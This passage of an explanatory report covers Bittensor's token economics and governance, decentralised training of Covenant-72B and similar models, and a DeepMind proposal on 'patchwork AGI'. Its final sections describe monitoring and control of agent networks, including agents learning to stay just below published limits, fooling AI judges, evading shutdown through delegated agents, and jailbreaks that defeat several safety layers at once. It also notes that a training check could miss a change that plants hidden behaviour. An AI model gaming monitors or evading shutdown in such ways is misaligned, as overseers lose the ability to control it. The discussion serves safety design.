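The records end there because Bittensor changed its economics the next day. The chain creates a fixed number of TAO, its main token, in every block and divides them among the subnets. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators on a central "root" network decided the split. Since then, each subnet has had its own token, called alpha, and the split has depended on trading in those tokens.

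Each subnet has a pool that holds some TAO and some alpha. Anyone can put in one and take out the other, and in the simplest case the price of alpha is the amount of TAO divided by the amount of alpha. If a pool contains 1,000 TAO and 20,000 alpha, one alpha costs 0.05 TAO. Ana thinks the subnet is promising and puts in 100 TAO. The pool keeps the product of the two amounts constant, so she receives 1,818 alpha, and the price rises by 21% to 0.0605 TAO. If her purchase also raises the average price and other subnets' prices stay the same, the subnet will receive a larger share of new TAO.

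Using token prices to set subnet rewards resembles Hayek's argument for prices, because people who know something about a subnet can affect its rewards without persuading a committee. But in Hayek's example, buyers want tin because they can use it, whereas much of the value of a subnet's token, called alpha, may come from the TAO it attracts. Traders who expect a subnet to receive more TAO buy its alpha, which raises the price and brings in more TAO. A high price may therefore reflect good work or only the expectation of more rewards.

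The chain bases rewards on an average of past prices. For new subnets this average moves extremely slowly, which limits the effect of a sudden burst of buying. Bittensor has changed the reward rule several times. From November 2025 to June 2026, according to Bittensor's guide to emissions, rewards followed the net amount of TAO flowing into each subnet instead of the price, then returned to price.

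In July 2026 Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) acknowledged that a subnet nobody uses "still collects a slice of every block". To correct this, the developers added a gate, which Taostats' *Tao Emission* dates to July 27. If x is a subnet's share by price, after a reduction for any rewards it withholds from miners, and θ is the share of the subnet ranked 32nd, then the proportion of x that passes the gate is

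1 / (1 + (θ/x)³)

A subnet whose price share equals θ keeps half of its share of TAO. One at twice θ keeps 89%, and one at half of θ keeps 11%. The subnet at twice θ therefore receives 32 times as much TAO as the one at half of θ, with only four times the price share. The gate directs TAO towards subnets that traders already favour. It would cut off an unused subnet only if its price were low, and it could leave a useful subnet that traders had overlooked with little TAO.

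The subnet pays its participants in its alpha. By default, 18% goes to the owner, 41% to the miners, and 41% to the validators and the people who have staked with them. Since the change, an owner can alter the split, but the miners must get at least 33% and the validators can get at most 50%.

### Concentration since the change

There appears to be no newer study on the scale of Lui and Sun's, but Bittensor has published some figures of its own. Its *Root Reborn* puts the stake delegated to root validators at 5.4 million TAO in the summer of 2026, nearly half of all TAO issued. In each subnet, a root validator's TAO counts towards its voting weight at 0.18 per token, alongside any alpha it holds.

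The root validators' 5.4 million TAO therefore carry about as much weight as 970,000 alpha tokens in any subnet where they all take part. In Targon, an older subnet with 5.9 million alpha, that would be about 14% of the votes if holders staked all of the alpha. In a young subnet with 500,000 alpha, it would be about 66%, enough to decide every miner's reward. Since the 2025 change, root validators no longer have the power to divide TAO among the subnets, but they can still dominate the scoring in a new subnet until its own token holders outweigh them.

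### Covenant AI leaves

Covenant AI ran three subnets and had used the network to train Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. On April 9, 2026, its founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving, saying that one man, Steeves, still controlled Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reports that TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours. Steeves replied point by point the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

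| Dare's accusation | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended the rewards to Covenant's subnets. | He has no power to do so. He sold some of his alpha in them because they were not running, and anyone's sales have the same effect. |
| He took away Covenant's power to moderate its own chat channels. | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism and later restored the ability. |
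| He single-handedly deprecated the subnets' infrastructure. | He was not sure what this meant. |
| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on Covenant. | The sales were less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. |

The first accusation and Steeves's answer may describe the same event. In April 2026 rewards depended on the flow of TAO into and out of each subnet, so a large holder could reduce a subnet's rewards directly by selling its alpha, without special privileges. Steeves was probably right that he could not simply switch the rewards off, but Dare could still be right that Steeves had cut them. Steeves also said that the three subnets were withholding nearly all of their miners' rewards, in which case a cut would have taken little from the miners.

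The 1% figure measures the sales against Steeves's own investment, but their effect on the price depends on the size of the pool, so they may still have been large. As co-founder, he could also influence other traders simply by selling, and he acknowledged that he could not avoid being visible.

Steeves did not answer the broader charge that he controlled the Triumvirate, Bittensor's name for the holders of its three keys. Dare was at least right that a very small group could change the rules. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, any two of the three holders can upgrade the blockchain without a vote by token holders. A "senate" of large validators once had a nominal role, but the current software contains no voting system.

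It is harder to establish whether Steeves directs that group. The Opentensor Foundation, which employs the keyholders, has not published their names. Steeves stepped down as the foundation's chief executive in February 2026, two months before the dispute. He is now a core developer at the Rao Foundation, which writes the main software and runs the nodes that produce the blocks.

People who had bought the tokens of Covenant's subnets had put money into a team that could leave without notice, and some of them criticised Dare for leaving that way. Covenant's departure was less of a problem for the network, which could replace the team. Steeves relaunched subnet 3, where Covenant had trained its models, within about a week, according to *From crisis to conviction* in the community newsletter TAO Times.

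### What changed in governance afterwards

On the evening Covenant left, Steeves announced that Bittensor would invent "lock-based subnet ownership", and it took effect on the chain in July. Arbos (2026) explains in *The V431 Upgrade* that holders can lock alpha to gradually earn a score called conviction. Once a subnet is more than a year old and total conviction exceeds 10% of its outstanding alpha, the account with the most conviction becomes the owner and receives the owner's share of the rewards.

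If someone locks an amount L and leaves it locked, their conviction after t days is

L × (1 − e^(−t/43))

It reaches 63% of L after 43 days and 86% after 86 days. The owner's own locked tokens count in full immediately. Suppose a subnet has 4 million alpha, its owner has locked 300,000, and a challenger locks 500,000. Their combined total passes the 10% threshold after about 10 days, but the challenger needs about 39 days to overtake the owner. During that time the owner can lock more alpha, and other holders can lock theirs in support of either side.

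Steeves argued that the rule would let investors see well in advance that an owner was unlocking tokens, so they could sell or back another team. That would help people in the position of Covenant's investors, but it does not address Dare's complaint about who controls the network. The rule may even make owners less secure, since anybody who can afford enough alpha can now take over an established subnet.

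The planned voting system relates more directly to Dare's complaint. Bittensor's governance plan describes how a software change would pass through that system.

1. One of up to 20 appointed proposers submits the change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote. Two votes in favour send the proposal on, and without them it fails.
3. Up to 32 people then review it over one to two days. They are the owners of 16 highly priced subnets and 16 of the largest stakers.
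4. If at least 51% of the reviewers vote against the change, it fails. If at least 75% vote for it, it takes effect at once. Otherwise it takes effect when the time runs out.

If this system works as planned, two keyholders will no longer be able to change the network in secret or against the wishes of most reviewers. But reviewers who don't respond count as consenting, so with all 32 seats filled, 17 of them would have to object within two days to stop a change. Reviewers would get their seats through wealth or their subnets' prices, and the proposers and keyholders would be appointed. No change could start without a proposer or pass without the Triumvirate, so ordinary token holders could not force a reform.

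Around the time conviction was about to launch, TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that Steeves was promising on-chain governance that summer, after which the Opentensor Foundation would eventually dissolve. The new governance system was still not running in early August. In June, Steeves published a roadmap with a target of full decentralisation by about December 2027, according to Blockworks.

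### Token subsidies and paying customers

The first halving, in December 2025, cut the creation of new TAO from one per block to 0.5, or about 3,600 a day. At about $250 per TAO, the price CoinGape reported, the new tokens are worth about $900,000 a day, or $330 million a year. Existing holders bear the cost, because new tokens dilute the value of the old ones. At this rate the supply of 11.2 million TAO would grow by almost 12% in the next year.

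The chain puts new TAO into the subnets' pools or uses it to buy alpha. Participants receive alpha instead, which they can sell. In an August 2026 snapshot, Targon's participants were earning one alpha per block, worth 0.0566 TAO at the going price, while the chain was adding 0.0377 TAO per block to the pool. If the participants had sold all their alpha, the new TAO would have covered about two-thirds of its value, and the price would have fallen unless other buyers had covered the rest.

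Those buyers could be customers, a subnet's owner spending income from customers, or speculators. The reward formula uses the price of alpha and the share of miners' rewards that a subnet withholds, but not the subnet's sales to customers. A subnet with paying customers gets more TAO only if someone uses the income to buy its alpha, or if traders buy it because they expect the income to last.

There appears to be no public total of customer payments across the network to compare with the $330 million. In a review of AI tokens, Mafrur found little use of such marketplaces in general. The developers have admitted that unused subnets were collecting rewards, which suggests that much of the subsidy went to work nobody was buying.

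Chutes, a subnet that runs AI models for customers, received 9.3% of the network's new tokens when CVJ.CH described it. At the current rate of issuance and a price of $250 per token, that share is worth roughly $30 million a year. Chutes would need to earn that much from customers each year to match its subsidy.

A new market may need a subsidy to attract sellers before it has buyers, so Bittensor's subsidy is not in itself a sign of failure. But the rate of subsidy is due to halve again when the supply reaches 15.75 million TAO, which would take about three and a half years at the present pace. Miners, validators and owners would then earn less, unless customers were paying more or the price of TAO had doubled.

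## Training a large model over the internet, 2020 to 2026

Decentralised training means training one model on computers in many places, linked by ordinary internet connections. Researchers have attempted it since 2020. It is harder than answering a prompt or storing a file, which one machine can do alone. The main difficulty is the amount of data the machines have to exchange, which is also the main reason companies train models inside a single building. Covenant AI, which left Bittensor in April 2026, had used the network to train a large language model on machines belonging to strangers.

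### Why training normally happens in one building

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At each training step, the processors read a batch of text, measure how badly the model predicts it, and calculate a gradient, a list showing how to change every parameter to reduce the error. A large model needs many processors, so each takes a different share of the text. They exchange and average their gradients, then all make the same change. None can begin the next step until the exchange has finished.

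The gradient is as long as the model itself. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long the exchange would take for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second:

2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per update

The factor of 2 covers sending and receiving. DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 updates, so the run would last roughly 5,000 years. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the model could have only about 600 million parameters.

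Data centres have links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second, and they also cope better with breakdowns than open networks do. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) cites the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which used 16,384 processors and suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta could replace a faulty processor and resume from a saved copy of the model. In an open network, the owner of a machine can switch it off for good without telling anyone.

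### Many local steps between exchanges

In an early success in 2021, volunteers with consumer hardware took 22 days to finish a training run that would have taken over three months on a standard server with eight processors, according to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026). The organisers admitted only approved participants and assumed that they all calculated honestly. Each participant had to hold a full copy of the model.

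Most later runs are based on DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It lets the machines exchange updates much less often.

1. Every participant starts with the same model.
2. Each one trains its copy on different text for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each one subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones. The difference is called a pseudo-gradient, because it does the job of a gradient but sums up many steps.
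4. The participants average their pseudo-gradients, update the shared model and start again.

With 500 local steps, participants exchange data one five-hundredth as often, and Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss of quality. But the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, which limits how long they can go between exchanges.

*OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reproduced the result with a model of 1.1 billion parameters and trained across continents, using four workers that ran for about 67 minutes between exchanges. Later that year the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (fragments of words). Up to 14 approved participants ran 100 local steps at a time, which took about 38 minutes, and then spent about eight minutes exchanging data, so their processors were idle for almost a fifth of the run.

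### Sending only the largest changes

Participants can also send less in each exchange. SparseLoCo, the method Covenant used, sends only the largest changes, rounds them heavily and keeps the rest for later. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas, in which θ is the shared model's parameters and θ(r) is participant r's copy after its local steps.

Δ(r) = θ − θ(r)

sent(r) = Q(Top-k(β × e(r) + Δ(r)))

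new e(r) = β × e(r) + Δ(r) − sent(r)

new θ = θ − α × average of sent(r)

Top-k keeps the k largest values in each block of parameters and sets the others to zero. Q rounds the remaining values to a few bits. The term e(r), called error feedback, is the participant's record of what it has not yet sent, and β (0.95 in Covenant's run) gradually shrinks old entries. The learning rate α sets how far the shared model moves.

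For example, suppose a participant can send a change to only one of two parameters each round. In the first round the changes are 0.50 and 0.30, so it sends 0.50 and records 0.30. In the next round they are 0.20 and 0.15. Adding 95% of the recorded 0.30 raises the second change to 0.435, so the participant sends that one. If a parameter keeps moving slightly in the same direction, its changes add up until the participant sends them.

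Covenant's run kept 64 values from each block of 4,096, or one in 64. Each value needed 2 bits for its size and 12 bits for its position in the block. Sending 64 parameters in full would take 64 × 32 = 2,048 bits, whereas SparseLoCo uses 14, about 146 times less. For a model with 72.7 billion parameters, that reduces each participant's upload from about 290 gigabytes to 2. Since the participants also exchanged data only every 30 steps, they sent about 4,400 times less than if they had sent every value in full at every step.

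*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that quality fell substantially when Top-k was added to DiLoCo and participants sent only a small fraction of the changes, even with error feedback. SparseLoCo did better than ordinary DiLoCo at every interval tested, from 15 to 100 local steps. One possible reason is that DiLoCo gives the shared model momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and SparseLoCo does not.

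### Splitting the model across machines

All of these methods require every participant to hold the whole model, so the participant with the least memory limits the model's size. Pluralis, a research company, splits the model instead. Each machine holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its results to a machine with the next stage. This requires communication for every piece of text, but Pluralis compresses the results about a hundredfold. Slow links are also less of a problem for larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the data sent between stages but quadruples the computation.

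The most recent run, Pluralis-8B, divided a model of 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages, with several machines holding copies of each.

1. A program called a trainer, which holds none of the model and needs no graphics processor, sends a piece of text to a machine that has the first stage.
2. The machine returns its result. The trainer forwards this to a machine with the second stage, and so on until the last stage calculates the error.
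3. The trainer goes back through the stages in reverse order, and each machine works out the changes to its own layers.
4. Every 20 steps, the machines that share a stage average their parameters in the background.

Trainers send more work to faster machines and skip any that fail. A machine that joins with an out-of-date copy of the model only receives averages for 400 steps, then trains on real text for another 100 before its own parameters count towards the averages.

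The run lasted 40 days and used 500 billion tokens. The 330 machines, most with consumer graphics processors, joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system was 63% as efficient as a data-centre setup, measured in text processed per unit of computing power, and the model's error stayed close to that of a centrally trained version. Pluralis had earlier trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade processors.

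Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized", because it depended on Pluralis's own machines. Only those machines calculated the averages, and Pluralis controlled the one program that admitted newcomers. Pluralis wants contributors to own a model together without any of them holding all of it, so that nobody can take a copy and stop paying the others. But its machines saved every stage to cloud storage, so Pluralis could presumably have assembled the complete model.

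### How strangers trained Covenant-72B

Covenant AI announced its 72-billion-parameter model on March 10, 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Unlike INTELLECT-1's, its training run was permissionless. At least 70 participants contributed, but each round was limited to 20 and averaged only about 17. Lidin and colleagues trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all web text, and released it for anyone to download.

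In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 local steps, and then uploaded their compressed changes to storage run by Cloudflare. Everyone downloaded the selected changes and updated their copies of the model. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the processors were working about 94.5% of the time.

Lidin and colleagues say the participants managed this with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second, but the figures seem inconsistent. If twenty participants published 2 gigabytes each, everyone would have to download nearly 40 gigabytes, which takes about ten minutes at that speed. The timing would make sense if the limit was really 500 megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast and more than most home connections can handle.

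Each participant also needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, far more hardware than most people own. Steffen Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, says the eight together rent for about $50 an hour. Cruz, who works at Macrocosmos, the developer of a rival training system on Bittensor, calls this "permissionless" in the protocol but not in who can take part. The run took 6,190 rounds, or about three months without a pause. At Cruz's price, renting machines for the 24 participants active in a typical round would cost around $2.7 million over the whole run.

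### How Gauntlet scores contributions

A participant could skip the training and submit random numbers, or copy someone else's work, and still claim the tokens. Covenant guards against this with a procedure called Gauntlet, in which a validator decides whose changes go into the shared model.

1. The validator runs quick checks on every submission, such as whether the participant is working from the current version of the model.
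2. For some of the participants, it measures how well the model predicts a small sample of text before and after applying their change. The improvement is called the LossScore.
3. It compares the improvement on text it assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. A participant whose change helps more with the other text gets a negative score, because it probably did not train on its assigned text.
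4. It keeps a running rating for each participant, so a lucky round counts for little.
5. It selects the best contributors and rescales their changes towards the median size, so no single one can dominate the average.

The network always had a few more active participants than places, so another could step in when one left.

Training is easier to check than most AI work that Bittensor pays for, because a computer can calculate whether a change improves the prediction of known text. Testing a small sample also takes much less computation than 20 minutes of training. But the LossScore measures only prediction, so it would probably not detect a malicious change that improves the predictions and also teaches the model some hidden behaviour.

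Decisions about the model also remained centralised under Gauntlet. Covenant chose the design and the training text. It lengthened the training schedule when fewer participants joined than expected, and reduced the learning rate α from 1 to 0.65 when progress stalled late in the run.

### How good Covenant-72B is

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two models trained in data centres and two earlier ones trained over the internet. The scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt.

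| | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B | K2 Diamond | Consilience | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, billions | 72 | 70 | 65 | 40 | 10 |
| Tokens, trillions | 1.1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Training | Internet, open | Data centre | Data centre | Internet, approved members | Internet, approved members |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 31.1 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 55.8 | 71.8 |
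| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 | 76.1 | 77.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 35.2 | 43.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 63.7 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 57.0 | 63.3 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 24.2 | 32.7 |

Covenant-72B is far better than the earlier models trained over the internet and roughly level with the two trained in data centres, Llama 2 70B and K2 Diamond. It beats Llama 2 70B on two of the seven tests and K2 Diamond on three, despite training on less text than either. (K2 Diamond comes from the research group LLM360 and is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi models.) Neither data-centre model represents the frontier of 2026, since Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 and the K2 Diamond paper dates from 2025.

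The MMLU lead also depends on the last 1.3% of the training text, 14 billion tokens of a curated mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. This stage raised Covenant-72B's score from 62.5, about three points below both rivals, to 67.1. The increase supports Lidin and colleagues' view that differences in data explain the remaining gaps more than the slow connections do. Differences in data may also explain the results on the tests Covenant-72B won.

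After further training to follow instructions, the chat version scored 26.3% on the MATH competition problems, compared with 10.7% for Llama 2's chat version and 19.1% for K2's. Llama 3.1 8B, which the Economy of Minds experiments used as a deliberately weak model, has a published score of 51.9% on the same test, although the test conditions may have differed.

A much smaller model from the same subnet has since overtaken Covenant-72B. After Covenant left, the subnet switched to a contest in which each miner trained alone, starting from the current best model. A miner who produced a model that predicted text measurably better replaced the leader. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports 2,163 challenges and 203 changes of leader between June and August 2026. The best model has 8.6 billion parameters and averages 62.3% on 11 tests, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B. Miners could train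 on whatever they liked, which presumably included text written by stronger models. Because the contest doesn't combine many machines into one larger training system, each step can be only as large as one miner can run alone.

### The claims of a larger run

Two weeks after Covenant's announcement, 0G Labs (2026), which develops a blockchain for AI, said that it had trained a larger model eight months earlier. It called the 107-billion-parameter DiLoCoX-107B the largest decentralised AI model on record.

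For *DiLoCoX* (2025), Qi, Zhu and colleagues at China Mobile and 0G trained a 107-billion-parameter model for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They used 160 processors in 20 machines and simulated a slow network by limiting the connections between the machines to 1 gigabit per second. They describe no outside participants.

0G's method, which combines pipeline stages, local steps and compression, processed text 357 times as fast as the naive method on the same slow connection. But it reached only 3,728 tokens a second, and at that rate Covenant's 1.1 trillion tokens would take more than nine years. It also finished with a loss of 4.20, compared with 3.90 for the naive method. A loss of 4.20 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 1.5% on average, so 0G had only begun to train the 107-billion-parameter model. In its announcement,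 it promised to retrain the model publicly and release it.

Macrocosmos's Orion-100B, from mid-2026, appears to be the largest run since Covenant by parameters. It trained over the internet on 48 single processors in five American data centres, with its 100 billion parameters split into 16 stages. Cruz estimates that it trained about 65% as fast as the same processors would have in one place. Macrocosmos rented all of the machines and stopped because of the cost after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant's total. At about 9,000 tokens a second, reaching that total would have taken nearly four years. Cruz presents the run as a test of the system, not a usable model, and plans to admit outside participants later.

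Bittensor's supporters have talked about training larger models. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz described a bet on a trillion-parameter run. By August, the subnet had published a 110-billion-parameter design, greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, but its parameters were still random and training had not begun.

### How far such training could grow

Supporters think the main obstacles have gone. The Fair Observer opinion article *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) argues that decentralised networks are closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. Epoch AI's figures give this some support. The computing used in the largest decentralised runs grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and late 2025, or roughly 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold a year for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and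 a half years.

Connection speed may not prevent the training of large models over the internet. Epoch AI calculates that rounding INTELLECT-1's updates to 4 bits and sending a quarter of them would allow a model eight times as large. Such a model would also need about eight times as much text, so the run could use about 64 times as much computing without faster connections.

With DiLoCo, however, a run with eight participants needs about 1.5 times as much computing as a run with one to reach the same result. If each further eightfold increase multiplies the computing by 1.5 again, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much as a centralised one. Nobody has tested this at close to that scale.

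A harder problem is getting enough machines. Epoch AI estimated that Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, processed 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times less than one of the largest data centres. The gap looks much larger when calculated from Lidin and colleagues' own figures. About 17 participants processed some 200 million tokens in each 21-minute round, which works out at about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, roughly 4,000 times less than the data centre. Epoch AI may have used the processors' theoretical peak for Templar, while assuming that the data centre ran at 30% of its peak.

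The machines do exist. The leading AI labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, though their share may grow. To estimate how much a dispersed network could attract, Epoch AI looked at two precedents:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly what companies used for the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 3.
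- Bitcoin's miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. Spent on AI instead, that would buy a data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

Folding@home relied on goodwill towards medical research, which a commercial model may not attract. Bitcoin's equipment cannot train AI, so the comparison is only about how much money an open network can attract. Bittensor's subsidy of about $330 million a year is around 1% of the value of that equipment and is shared among all its subnets.

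Epoch AI concludes from these precedents that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, enough to sustain the fast growth for three to six years. It still does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade, but it thinks they will limit what regulators can achieve by monitoring large data centres.

Companies with their own data centres can use the same methods. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, with a version of DiLoCo that tolerates hardware failures. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers how a company might split a far larger run among several sites, because 10 gigawatts of power is hard to find in one place. In both cases one company owns all the hardware and can afford much faster links than volunteers have.

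### Covenant's computing compared with Claude's

A common rule estimates training computation as six operations per parameter per token, two for making a prediction and four for working out the changes. For Covenant-72B that gives

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²³ operations

Kaplan said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Covenant-72B took a two-hundredth of that ceiling. IT之家 reports that many of the Claude models took far less than the ceiling, so the gap for those is smaller. In late 2025 Epoch AI had estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the computing of the largest centralised ones, such as xAI's Grok 4. On Kaplan's figures, an open network might need only a few dozen times Covenant's computing to match the training of some recent Claude models.

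That would not be enough to match the models themselves. Kaplan attributes most recent progress to better algorithms, and the leading labs keep many of those secret. This comparison also leaves out the computing power they use for experiments before the final run. An open project has to publish much of its method so that strangers can take part, so it cannot easily keep an advantage.

Growth in decentralised runs also seems to have slowed since Covenant-72B. At 20-fold a year, the largest run should have grown about ninefold in the nine months to December 2026. By the same rule, Pluralis-8B used about 2.6 × 10²² operations and Orion-100B less than 10²¹. The miners' total for Teutonic-I is unknown, but no joint run since March appears to have used more computing than Covenant-72B. One slow period is weak evidence against a five-year trend, particularly because Covenant, the team behind the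 record, had just left its network.

Open networks may be better suited to reinforcement learning, which depends less on fast connections. Much of the work is generating attempts at a task, which each machine can do separately, even with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. Reinforcement learning has also produced some of the recent gains, including the jump from GPT-4o to o1.

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 over the internet in 2025, using more than 800 machines to generate attempts at problems. These machines used four times as much computing as the ones that updated the model. But INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a model the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained, and Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

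## The hypothesis that general intelligence emerges from a network of agents, 2025 to 2026

Decentralised training still produces a single model, however many machines share the work. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025, revised May 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that AGI may instead first appear as "patchwork AGI", meaning general ability that a network of specialised agents has collectively but no single agent has alone.

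They don't estimate how likely this is. They object that nearly all safety methods assume one powerful system from one developer, who can test it, correct it and decide whether to release it. If AGI formed in a network of agents from many companies, no developer would have the whole system to test, and possibly nobody would notice it had formed.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the unevenness of AI skills. A model may answer PhD-level questions and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models also had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. (A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes about half the time.)

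Developers add to the unevenness when they turn models into agents by surrounding them with scaffolding (instructions, tools and control programs). Scaffolding that makes an agent better at reading contracts may make it worse at other work. The result could be a population of agents with complementary skills.

Cost favours the same outcome. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. Progress would then come largely from better ways of sending each task to the right agent, much as in Drexler's model of AI services.

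Specialised agents must communicate to combine their skills. Common standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol for connecting AI systems to tools and data, let agents find and use one another's skills.

How quickly a network forms depends on transaction costs (the trouble and expense of finding an agent, agreeing terms and fitting its work into a business). Electricity and computers spread slowly because firms had to reorganise around them. If agents follow the same pattern, the network will stay sparse for some time. If standards cut transaction costs to almost nothing, firms could adopt agents so quickly that the network grows faster than the safeguards.

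Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the result with a financial report:

1. Agent A, which coordinates the others, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The four can do together what none can do alone, but this seems to be mostly because each lacks the others' tools. B can search and D can run code because somebody gave them those tools, and a single agent with all the tools might manage the whole report. Economy of Minds created its specialists in the same way, and on financial questions its market did only slightly better than one agent with every tool. A more convincing patchwork would combine things that one owner could not simply give to one agent, such as private data, a licence or an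 unusual skill.

People could also be part of the network. An agent cannot appear in court or inspect a factory, but it could hire someone who can, and that person might not know what the network as a whole was doing.

The agents might form a group that acts as one entity, such as a fully automated firm, or trade in a market where prices coordinate them. General ability could build up gradually as the network gained skills, or jump when someone introduced a better orchestrator, the program that divides up and assigns tasks. Agents that could find and pay one another might not need an orchestrator.

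### How anyone would know

Under the proposal, monitors would look for several signs of patchwork AGI rather than rely on a single test. One sign would be a sudden jump in the problems that the agents can solve together, especially if the agents were also gathering resources and coordinating more. Monitors would also map which agents interact and look for a cluster turning into an "intelligence core". Other signs would include one group taking a large share of the computing power, or an agent creating new agents unusually fast.

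These signs are better for detecting a sudden arrival than a gradual one, although Tomašev and colleagues consider both possible. A network that gained one skill a week might never produce a jump. A cluster at the centre of the map might also be just a popular translation service. Periodically testing the whole network on a wide range of tasks would be a more direct check, but somebody would have to decide which agents count as part of it, and agents can be copied, deleted or replaced by proxies.

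### Four layers of protection

The safeguards come in four layers: market design, baseline agent safety, monitoring and regulation.

The rules of the market get the most attention. Every agent would have a cryptographic identity linked to the verified legal identity of its owner. This would make it harder for one party to pose as many, but would exclude the anonymous accounts that permissionless networks allow. Agents would trade inside a sandbox, where they could reach the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure only through monitored gateways.

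Fees would discourage agents from harming others. If one agent fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries, every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate. Agents would therefore pay a high fee to add an entry that was 95% redundant and a low fee to add something new. An agent that took on a high-stakes task would have to post a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity surged.

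The bonds, and payments for any complicated work, depend on AI judges, because a smart contract cannot assess the quality of a report. Buterin's objection to AI judges also applies here, since participants would profit from finding inputs that fool the judges. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to provide the judges, and accept that the judges would need protection from manipulation.

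Safety could also put agents at a disadvantage in the market. An agent that checks its work carefully is slower and more expensive, so buyers who cannot see the difference will choose a careless one. The proposed remedy is a safety certificate that buyers would pay extra for, but it is not always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

Baseline agent safety sets conditions for entering the market. Each agent would have to resist hostile inputs, run in its own sandbox and stop when an authorised overseer told it to. Stopping is harder in a network. If Ana's agent has hired three others, and one of those has hired more, switching off Ana's agent leaves the rest running, so the market would have to track every delegated job.

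Monitoring would include human overseers who could intervene, repeated simulated attacks, and tools for finding the cause of a failure. Monitors would keep some thresholds secret, because agents would probably learn to stay just below any published limit.

Regulation would assign responsibility for what agents do. The law might hold a group of agents liable as a single entity, as it does a company for the actions of its employees. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents and refuse to cover those without adequate controls, which would keep uninsured agents out of the market. Regulators could also tax or inspect any group of agents that gained too much power or computing capacity.

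The four layers add much protection only if they fail independently, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If each layer missed one attack in ten, and the misses were unrelated, one attack in 10,000 would get past all four. But if the agents, judges and monitors ran on the same model, one jailbreak might defeat several layers at once, and the share of attacks that get through could be much closer to one in ten.

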